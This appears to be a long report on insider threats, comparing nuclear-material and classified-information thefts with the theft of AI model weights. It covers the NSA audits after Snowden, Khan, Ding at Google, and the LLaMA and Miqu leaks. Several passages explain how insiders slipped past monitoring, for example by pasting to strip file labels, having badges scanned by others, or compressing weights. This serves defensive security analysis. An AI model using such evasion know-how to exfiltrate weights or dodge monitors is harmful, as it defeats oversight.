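Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, then gave many of them to journalists. The NSA's response is the closest large-scale test of a two-person rule for information that an insider can copy.

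Snowden was a system administrator, and people who keep a network running have unusually wide access to it. The Washington Times (2013) reported that about 1,000 others at the NSA, mostly contractors, had the same kind of access. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told the House Intelligence Committee on 18 June 2013 that the NSA was working on a two-person rule for administrators and "a way of blocking people from taking information out of our system". A month later he said two administrators would have to work simultaneously to reach key information, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013).

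The National Security Agency (NSA) drew up 40 security measures, which it called Secure the Net, and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The resulting audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until June 2017, when the department released a redacted version in response to a freedom of information request (Government Executive, 2017).

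The auditors chose the seven measures they thought mattered most for insider threats and visited four sites. The NSA had fully implemented two of the seven.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Limit administrators' access according to their tasks | In effect |
| Count the administrators and withdraw access they did not need | In effect |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in effect |
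| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in effect, but not for all high-risk users |
| Monitor the activities of users with special access | Not effectively in effect |
| Reduce the number of users with special access | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | The number rose |

Staff followed a consistent process for authorising entry to the data centres. But at three of the four sites the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Even if two people entered a room together, as the rule required, one of them could still reach a machine that should have been locked.

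The two-person rule in the audit was also narrower than the one Alexander had described. It controlled entry to rooms, which makes it harder to walk out with a disk but does not stop an administrator from copying files at a desk elsewhere. For administrators' work on the network, the NSA introduced two-stage authentication, which normally means one person proves their identity in two ways. This helps against stolen passwords but does not involve a second person.

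The agency's attempt to reduce access failed for a more basic reason: it did not know how many people had access. It had kept its list of users with special access in a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce. Its list of people allowed to move data on removable media was corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In early 2014 it made everyone in the second group reapply, compared the number of applications with its own unsupported estimate of the earlier total, and reported a reduction. The number rose over the next 12 months. For some measures, officials wrote the internal report after declaring the measure complete.

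The NSA accepted the recommendations but called its progress "a good news story". It said it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, that no single measure could stop every threat, and that it relied on several layers of defence. The auditors agreed that nobody could eliminate the risk, but thought the agency should have planned how to measure whether each step worked.

Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's inspector general had found that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) listed the same finding as still open, eight years after Snowden's leaks. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists open recommendations only by number, so the public cannot tell whether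 the agency has since fixed the problem.

These audits measured whether the NSA followed its rule, not whether the rule stopped thefts. They are still a warning for AI companies, because the NSA did not put the rule fully into practice even though it had just suffered one of the largest leaks in its history and Congress was watching.

### Leaks after 2013

FBI agents arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, on 27 August 2016, two days before the date on the audit. Over about two decades, including the three years after Alexander promised the two-person rule, he had taken classified papers and files home and kept them in his house, shed and car. Martin had access through his ordinary work, so a rule covering machine rooms would not have stopped him from taking documents home from his desk.

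In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia, printed an intelligence report and mailed it to a news organisation. Investigators found that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet. They used the logs to identify her within days, but the journalists already had the document.

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force inspector general reported that members of his unit had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need, and that some deliberately withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. Designers of reliability programmes worry about this reluctance to report. Supervision was also lacking, since night-shift staff could spend hours alone in parts of the building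 and nobody controlled what they printed.

### AI tools for finding nuclear insiders

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) examined whether software could detect what colleagues at nuclear sites miss or do not report. The three work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, which published the study in May 2026. They reviewed research and commercial products but did not test any tool on real employees.

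Baweja and colleagues point out that software can monitor continuously and combine small signs from several systems. A door log may show that an employee came in at night, and a network log that the same employee moved an unusual amount of data. Each entry might look harmless to the person responsible for that log. Other tools check identity documents, look for drowsiness or drunkenness on camera, or search a plant's accounts for unusual movements of nuclear material.

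The main obstacle is the shortage of known insiders. Developers need examples of theft to train and test a tool, but very few nuclear cases are public. They have to test it on substitutes, such as simulated thefts, and a tool that does well on those may fail on real ones. Researchers who trained software on a digital model of a research reactor classified events with 99 percent accuracy, but Baweja and colleagues warn that even high accuracy can be of little use when the event is very rare.

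Suppose a site has 10,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft, and a tool classifies each person correctly 99 percent of the time. The tool will probably flag the thief, but also about 100 innocent people. If the site repeats the test every month and the errors are independent, the tool will flag more than 1,100 innocent employees at least once in a year. More capable AI might lower the error rate, but developers would still have few real cases to prove it with.

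Baweja and colleagues advise against using AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because they think it may be impossible to score a person's trustworthiness reliably. They would let software flag specific facts, such as an inconsistency in an employment record, and leave the judgement to trained staff. Those staff need to know what caused the alert, because people tend to trust a computer's answer even when it is wrong.

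Monitoring mistakes could seriously harm employees. Software that looks for abnormal behaviour may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent people, and a medical condition may look like drunkenness on camera. A manager could also use a monitoring system to harass somebody or punish them for complaining. The study recommends medical review, reviewers from varied backgrounds, and independent confirmation before anyone acts on a sign of impairment.

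Searching the material accounts looks more promising than scoring people. If software flags an odd transfer of uranium, staff can recount the cans, and they lose an afternoon if the alarm is false. The study recommends keeping such data separate from personnel evaluations. But an unusual transfer is often recorded under someone's name, so the separation may not last once an investigation begins.

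### Cost, morale and nationality

Having a second qualified person present takes a lot of staff time. If a team performs 20 sensitive tasks a day and each takes half an hour, the second person's presence adds ten hours of work a day, which is more than one full-time job. Approving each request remotely in five minutes would take under two hours. Employers therefore have a reason to choose remote approval, which is the weaker form, and approvers have a reason to hurry. Employers can keep the in-person form practical by reducing the number of tasks that need it, for instance by automating routine copying so that no employee handles the files.

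Staff may also resent being watched, and resentment is itself a motive for insiders. A reliability programme can discourage people from seeking treatment for depression or alcoholism if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. Schouten favours treating such problems as occupational health issues and encouraging employees to ask for help. Asking would be easier if employees were moved off sensitive work only temporarily and kept their pay. A two-person rule applies to everyone, so it doesn't single anyone out. It also protects honest employees, because a blackmailer has less reason to threaten somebody who cannot act alone.

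Discrimination by nationality is a more serious objection. The United States requires people who handle its nuclear materials to be citizens, and Schouten lists this among the causes of its staff shortage. AI companies recruit researchers worldwide and would lose many of them under such a rule. Supporters can point out that 57 percent of the spies in the 1990 to 2007 group had divided loyalties, and that a hostile government can pressure people through their foreign relatives.

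But the people in that study were Americans, so a citizenship requirement would have excluded few if any of them. Suspicion based on origin would also fall on many innocent employees, and those who felt mistreated might be less willing to report an approach by a foreign government. An employer can ask everyone about foreign contacts and outside payments, and investigate specific answers. It can also limit every employee's access in the same way, which would work against a thief of any nationality.

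## Copied nuclear secrets and the limits of the comparison

Thieves have also copied secrets from nuclear programmes, including bomb designs, centrifuge drawings and computer files. These thefts resemble the theft of weights more closely than Smirnov's theft of uranium does, because the owner still has the originals.

### Klaus Fuchs and the decoded messages

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and offered its secrets to the Soviet Union late that year. In 1943 the British sent him to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He worked on many of the designs and equations there, and passed technical information to a courier, Harry Gold. According to *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, his information and that from other sources helped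 Soviet scientists develop what was effectively a copy of the American bomb.

Fuchs's spying left no missing item for the laboratories to notice. In 1946 he returned to Britain to work at Harwell, the country's atomic research centre. MI5 reviewed his record, including prewar allegations of communism, and found nothing incriminating. He came under suspicion in 1949, about eight years after he started spying, because American codebreakers had deciphered Soviet messages that described his meetings with Gold. MI5 then intercepted his mail and telephone calls, but these revealed nothing incriminating either. He confessed after months of conversations with an interrogator, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March 1950, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog.

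Investigators therefore found the leak through a security mistake by the Soviets, who had received the secrets. They also had trouble establishing how much had leaked, because they couldn't weigh what was taken, as the police could with Smirnov's uranium. MI5 had to ask Fuchs what he had given away, and he refused to discuss parts of his spying.

### A. Q. Khan at Almelo

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium. Urenco used centrifuges, which spin at high speed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Khan's job was supposed to involve little secret information, so the Dutch security service ran only a simple administrative check on him.

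His access soon went beyond his post. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. His employers agreed to the visits even though he had no clearance for the plant. In late 1974 he was assigned to translate German designs for two advanced centrifuges and had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious and in 1975 twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report a foreign colleague. In 1976 he told his manager he was surprised that a foreign colleague handled information for which Veerman himself had needed vetting. He kept his remarks general because he knew that Khan and the manager got on well. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review of how the state had treated him, accepts that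 he gave these warnings but could not establish whether he named Khan on the telephone. A government inquiry in 1979 had dated his first warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan left.

In 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan, by then in Pakistan, asked him to photograph secret items. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a lack of work. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority later found it plausible that he lost his job because of his warnings.

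Dutch officials had also noticed Khan's curiosity, and in October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that intelligence agencies from several countries later used Pakistan's equipment purchases to work out what it was building. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 after learning of the enrichment plant, more than three years after Khan left the Netherlands.

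In October 1979 the Dutch interior minister told a parliamentary committee that nobody could be certain whether Khan had obtained vital data, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979). A secret government report from that July, obtained by the Dutch investigative radio programme Argos (2004), concluded that Khan could have gathered all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges and might have seen drawings of the most modern type. The version that parliament received in 1980 left out this type, as Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* explains. That version found no conclusive proof that Khan had deliberately taken secret data, but accepted that he had probably saved Pakistan considerable time. The government did not release the Bos working group's full report, *Investigative report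 Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), until December 2005, 30 years after Khan left.

In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but he won an appeal because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not renew the charges, partly because they could not obtain any of the documents he had taken.

### Two disks that never existed

In July 2004 staff taking an inventory at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, could not find two disks of classified data. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004) blamed "widespread disregard of security procedures by laboratory employees". On 16 July the laboratory's director stopped all work except critical activities.

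The disks were only part of the reason for the stand-down. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) notes that a laser had partially blinded a student two days earlier, after a year of other accidents. The director wanted to deal with safety and security together.

Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) notes reports by mid-August that the disks had never existed. The Energy Department eventually concluded the same. According to CBS News' *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*, somebody had recorded bar codes for two disks that were never created, and a separate FBI investigation supported this finding. Most low-risk work had resumed by mid-August, but the last activities did not return to normal until May 2005.

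The laboratory estimated that the stoppage cost $121 million, and the agency that oversees it gave an upper bound of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how much time staff spent on the stoppage. Both figures also include the response to the accidents, not only the disk scare. Other Energy Department sites stopped only their work with classified disks and drives until staff had counted them, at a total reported cost of $13.2 million.

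Staff at Los Alamos took inventory by comparing a list with what was on the shelves, as GE did at Wilmington when it identified two missing cans of uranium. Unlike GE's list, the one at Los Alamos was wrong. But even a correct list would have covered only the disks, not the information on them, so the count would still have been right if an employee had copied a disk and put it back. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, had admitted a few years earlier to copying classified files. He said he had disposed of the copies on site, but investigators never found them, according to the Sun Journal. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage.

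During the stoppage the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 vaults, each run by a few specialists. This made the items easier to count, but GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) still referred to the laboratory's inability to account for and control classified information.

### How a file differs from uranium

| | Uranium or plutonium | Model weights |
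|---|---|---|
| What remains after a theft | Less than before | The same file |
| Sign at the exit | Radiation, if a detector works | None |
| Recovery | Ends the theft if all the material comes back | Leaves any other copies in use |
| Making more | Needs an enrichment plant or a reactor | Takes hours and costs almost nothing |
| Amount a thief needs | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's rough standard | One complete copy |
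| Counting | Inexact, but the total cannot change by itself | Exact, but anyone with access can add copies |
| Value over time | Almost constant | Falls quickly |
| What else a thief needs | A weapon design, specialists and a workshop | Suitable chips and the model's architecture |

Copying a file removes nothing, so MUF stays at zero and the thief has no shortage to hide. People who steal physical material may have to hide one. Camp and Williams recount that a group of insiders at Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian nuclear plant, took 5 to 10 percent of an isotope solution and diluted the rest with distilled water. An inventory of the company's computers might still reveal an extra copy of a file, because a thief may need to assemble it on an ordinary machine before sending it out, but staff would have to search before the thief deletes it.

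Exit detectors do not work for model weights either. A Los Alamos technician, Alex Maestas, once tried to leave with 50 grams of gold contaminated with plutonium, and a radiation monitor caught him. A portable drive full of weights gives off nothing to distinguish it from a drive full of photographs, though guards can ban drives or search for them.

Once the police had seized Smirnov's jar, nobody could use that uranium in a bomb. If they seize a drive of stolen weights, the thief may still have another copy. Examining the drive and the thief's computers might make that seem unlikely but could not rule it out. An arrest may still deter other employees. The thief cannot use an encrypted file if the company still controls the key. Otherwise, the company has to stop the copy from leaving in the first place.

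Copying is also fast. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry a 2-terabyte file in about four and a half hours, so a thief could put copies in several countries within a day. Khan's designs also spread, but over decades. Laufer dates the first suspected deliveries of centrifuge parts to Iran to about 1989, and Khan began supplying Libya in 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that IAEA inspectors eventually found equipment based on Urenco's designs in both countries. The need for physical parts slowed the spread. Libya's order for 10,000 of the more advanced centrifuges, for example, required about a million parts.

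However, a thief may prefer not to share the weights. A government that stole a model to get ahead of its rivals would lose some of that advantage by passing the model on, and might reveal the theft. Because weights are easy to copy, nobody can guarantee that stolen ones will be contained, but they will not necessarily spread widely.

### Exact counts of something that can multiply

Plutonium does not appear or vanish by itself, apart from slow radioactive decay, so nuclear accountants can check the stock against the total in their books. Their difficulty is measuring the plutonium accurately. A computer can count a 2-terabyte file to the last byte, so the equivalent of sigma-MUF is zero. But weights can be copied, so knowing that a company had three copies yesterday does not tell anyone how many exist today.

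Stolen data must leave through a cable, a wireless link or a portable device. A company can therefore count the data going out, even though it cannot detect copying by checking what remains. It also knows the exact size of the file, whereas nuclear experts still disagree about how much plutonium a bomb needs. A thief with half of the weights could not run the model as it stands, although compression may reduce the amount of data the thief has to move.

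Even an exact count of the data someone read may not reveal why they read it. A log may show that an engineer read 2 terabytes of weights at two in the morning, but not whether he was repairing a server or stealing a model. Camp and Williams found that most of the insiders they studied used their everyday access, and concluded from this that tracking unusual behaviour is "likely insufficient" to identify people whose ordinary duties hide what they are doing. An engineer who moves weights between servers every day could make one more copy without standing out.

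The log must also be complete, because one that accurately records 99 percent of transfers may still miss the theft. Foremen at Apollo lost transfer slips before anyone entered them in the ledger, and an administrator who can switch off logging could create a similar gap on purpose.

### Falling value and the need for chips

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and plutonium-239 loses only about 0.3 percent of its atoms in a century. A thief could hide either for decades and still use it in a bomb. Stolen weights lose value because newer models do the same work more cheaply. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

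The rate varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. Free models also reduce the benefit of theft. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the most capable models.

A thief can still do a lot of harm in a year. Someone who wants to attack computer systems before their owners fix the flaws may need a lead of only a few weeks. Old weights also keep their abilities, so a model that can help somebody make a weapon today will still be able to do so in ten years, even if nobody would pay much for it by then. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips and software, which a thief could also use to run the stolen model more cheaply.

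The company therefore has the most reason to guard its newest model, and each new model is more expensive to replace than the last. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. A nuclear store has to protect the same material for decades, while an AI company may be able to relax its protection of a model once equally capable ones are freely available.

Building a bomb from copied designs took years, which gave other countries time to react. Khan brought his blueprints home to Pakistan in December 1975, and his laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978. Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon only in the mid-1980s, about ten years after he left the Netherlands. Meanwhile, it had to buy parts abroad, and those purchases exposed the programme.

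Weights are a finished product, so the thief mainly needs chips. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, holding it takes at least ten chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, so ten would cost several hundred thousand dollars. That price would stop many amateurs, unless they rented the chips, but not a government or a large company. Running the model for thousands of users takes far more chips. Demand for chips exceeds supply, so a large order might attract attention, as Pakistan's purchases did, but a thief who already owns a data centre would not need to place one.

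### What carries over

Access to a secret can still be recorded. Khan was at Almelo for 16 days for assigned work, and anyone who compared the visitors with their clearances would have found a mismatch. Glenn Souther, a US Navy reservist and one of the spies in Camp and Williams's study, worked at a secret facility that kept no record of when employees came and went. He came in at odd hours, when colleagues were less likely to notice his spying. Access records don't prove theft, but they give investigators a short list of people to question.

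Copying weights also takes time. The transfer that takes four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second would take nearly two days at a tenth of that speed. Staff can stop the transfer in that time, but only if somebody is watching and has the authority to cut the connection.

That person was hard to find in the Khan affair. The Dutch economics ministry was responsible for protecting the centrifuge project, and the interior ministry for the quality of the vetting. Members of the parliamentary committee objected that the decree governing the security services contained no such sharp division, and wanted everyone involved to know how far their responsibility went. Veerman's warnings reached a secretary and then a manager. By the time he gave details to the directors and a security officer, Khan was in Pakistan. In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked the prime minister why the Dutch had taken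 four years to tell the government of Britain, a partner in Urenco (Hansard, 1980).

At Los Alamos, by contrast, the director had the authority to stop the whole laboratory and used it. American rules allow 24 hours to check an alarm in a continuous nuclear process, but an AI company cannot wait that long because its weights could be stolen in five hours. It could instead block one employee's access or one connection within minutes, check the records, and stop other work only if the alarm remains unexplained. A false alarm would then delay one engineer by an afternoon instead of delaying the company's research by months.

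### Classified information as a model

Since a thief can copy both weights and secrets, an AI company might learn more from the protection of classified information than from nuclear accounting. The rules for classified information are based on the assumption that a leak may go unnoticed and cannot be undone, so they mainly limit who can see what.

Camp and Williams give this view some support, since the spies and nuclear insiders they compared had much in common. Electronic or physical surveillance helped investigators in five of the ten espionage cases. Three of those cases involved workplaces where people readily reported suspicious behaviour, and two of the three ended well for the investigators. None of the seven nuclear cases involved such a workplace. These numbers are too small to show how much reporting helps, and a report is useful only if somebody follows it up. Souther's former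 wife told the Navy in 1982 that he was spying, but investigators discounted her report. They interviewed him in 1986, and he then fled to the Soviet Union.

However, weights are much larger than most secrets. Fuchs could pass on an equation in conversation, but nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers. In this respect, weights are more like a heavy object in a storeroom, and the company can keep them in a few places with few exits.

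The classified-information model fits algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, better than it fits weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines how to protect them. A company can centralise its weights on secured servers, but its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. They can leak through a casual conversation or a screen that a visitor happens to see. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so stealing these insights could save a competitor years of work.

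Fuchs and Khan stole know-how, and the recipients still had to build something with it. A thief who takes model weights gets something that already works.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which insights could leak. The experts they consulted rated spying through human sources and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. These ratings are judgements, not counts of actual thefts. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, staff and systems so that few people know everything.

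Weights are likely to be easier to protect than insights, because most researchers can use a model without being able to copy its file, but they need to discuss ideas to make progress. According to the study, companies will probably need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication at the highest levels of protection. A company could also, according to the study, protect its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its insights only at the second. The two overlap, because someone who steals the weights can learn some of the techniques behind them.

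Secrecy rules do not have a very good record either. The NSA had vetted Snowden, and after his leaks it could not establish how many people had special access. An AI company can assume that a leaked file is gone for good and still take advantage of the weights' large size by monitoring the routes through which they could leave. That monitoring would not detect an engineer who remembers a training method and takes it to a competitor.

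## Insider cases at AI companies and leaked models

Most known insider cases at AI companies concern know-how and documents rather than weights. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing files from Google. xAI has sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging a similar theft. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan over a hidden recording device at OpenAI, but he has not been tried. Meta and Mistral did lose control of weights, after giving copies to people outside the company.

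### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs AI chips in its data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips and the systems built from them, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024). From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he moved some of this material to a personal Google account. He copied it into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those.

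The indictment covered more than 500 confidential files. Prosecutors later raised this to over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that followed the trial. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. These pages described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets did not include the weights of any model.

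In June 2022 a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was still working for Google when he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November 2023.

Google's security staff nearly caught Ding two weeks later. On 2 December he had uploaded 66 more files, some with information about Google employees, and the staff suspected he wanted to take colleagues with him to a new job. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he was not planning to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential files in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

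On 29 December Google learned about the pitch in Beijing from someone outside the company. Investigators then looked through Ding's network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Ding had resigned on 26 December and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the other seven counts, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized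 and feeble".

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), or $2,500, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By October Ding was appealing, and the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

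The harm is hard to judge. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Investors turned down an earlier pitch by Ding and Rongshu's chairman because it lacked technical detail.

### How Google missed the uploads

Google had the records that proved the theft long before anyone examined them. Its staff said at the trial that its software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. That is about two billion over the period of Ding's main uploads, or well over a million for each document he took. Nobody can read a log that long, so the company depends on software to flag suspicious entries.

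Ding's method defeated that software. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that copying and pasting had removed the labels the software relied on, such as the author's Google identifier and the folder a document came from. The new file therefore looked like something Ding had written himself. An engineer might also get a file of weights past a label-based check by renaming or repackaging it, but its size would be much harder to disguise. All of Ding's documents would probably fit on a phone, so Google's failure to notice them does not mean that it would miss several terabytes.

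The interview on 8 December was a better opportunity. American nuclear plants may close an alarm only after they find its cause or show that nothing is missing. Fuller instead accepted a signed assurance from the person under suspicion. Searching Ding's network history that day would have revealed his earlier uploads, as it did three weeks later. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he swore that he had deleted everything.

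Another control failed while Ding was in China that December. Google's system was supposed to raise an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Ding had asked an intern to scan his badge in California so that he would appear to be at the office. The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google told staff to return to the office. If many of them were working from home at the time, the alert would have produced many false alarms.

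Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip, but he was still able to delete evidence. The next morning he got into the building on a guest badge and began deleting thousands of PDF files from his laptop, which Google locked half an hour later. The logs still showed what he had done, but a thief could also have used that half hour to copy files already on the laptop to a portable drive.

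### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li was an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop its Grok models. In August 2025 xAI sued him in federal court in California, alleging that on 25 July he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal storage system. By that date he had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. He resigned on 28 July.

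According to the complaint, xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of its security software logs. xAI alleged that Li had renamed files and deleted his browser history to hide what he had done, and that he later admitted, at a meeting with his lawyer present, that he had taken files. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to prevent harm while the case continued and did not settle whether xAI's account was true.

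The complaint described the files broadly, as technology with features better than ChatGPT's, so it does not establish whether they included weights. If xAI's account is accurate, its monitoring worked much faster than Google's. But Li had left by the time anyone looked at the logs, and xAI had to ask a court to help recover the files. Someone who took weights could have copied them many times in 17 days.

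### The recording device at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that on or about 28 September 2026 he plugged a small audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into a television in an executive conference room. *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* (Dellinger, 2026) summarises the Justice Department's account, in which security staff found the device in a sweep on 30 September. On 5 October they photographed Alfozan apparently trying to retrieve it from behind the television, and found a similar device in his bag. Prosecutors also cite questions he asked a chatbot about building a recorder that runs continuously and encrypting its memory card.

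FBI agents arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison, but not with stealing trade secrets. Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that, according to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room. As an employee, however, he could get into the building, which would have been harder for an outsider.

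OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own statement, but it is consistent with the use of a microphone, which can't copy model weights. A recorder in that room could pick up research plans and product strategy, know-how that RAND's researchers considered harder to protect than weights. Prosecutors have not disclosed what the device captured, and its contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it.

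The court proceedings have so far concerned whether Alfozan might flee. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail on 19 October. Prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they also alleged a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son. The material released by mid-October contained no allegation that a foreign government had directed him.

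On 24 November Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. On 25 November they asked the court to take him back into custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates the hearing to 3 December. Alfozan is presumed innocent, and the bail dispute does not decide whether he planted the device.

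### A key to Anthropic's models

The contractors who obtained an API key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 were insiders with narrower access. They could send the models requests unrelated to their work, but the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

Someone with this kind of access can still do harm by asking the model for help with an attack or by training another model on its answers. The second model may imitate some of the original's abilities, but it will have different weights and usually be less capable. The harm also depends on how long the access lasts. The contractors' route stayed open for weeks because Anthropic did not know about it, much as Google did not know about Ding's uploads.

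### Two leaks of actual weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta considered each application separately. On 3 March someone on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. The files totalled about 235 GB. No one has publicly identified the person who posted the link, but the weights probably came from somebody whose application Meta had approved.

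Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already passing the files directly between their computers. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Pakistan, by contrast, needed years of work after Khan brought home his centrifuge drawings.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French AI company. Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said that the model was an old one and that the leaked copy was watermarked, meaning it contained a hidden mark. A developer that gives each customer a different mark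 can trace a leaked copy to the customer it came from, but only after finding the copy.

The leaked version was also compressed. The model had 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 GB in the usual format. Storing each weight less precisely can reduce this to roughly 50 GB, with some loss of quality. A thief could compress a model this way before moving it, so a company that watches for transfers as large as its original model might miss the smaller copy.

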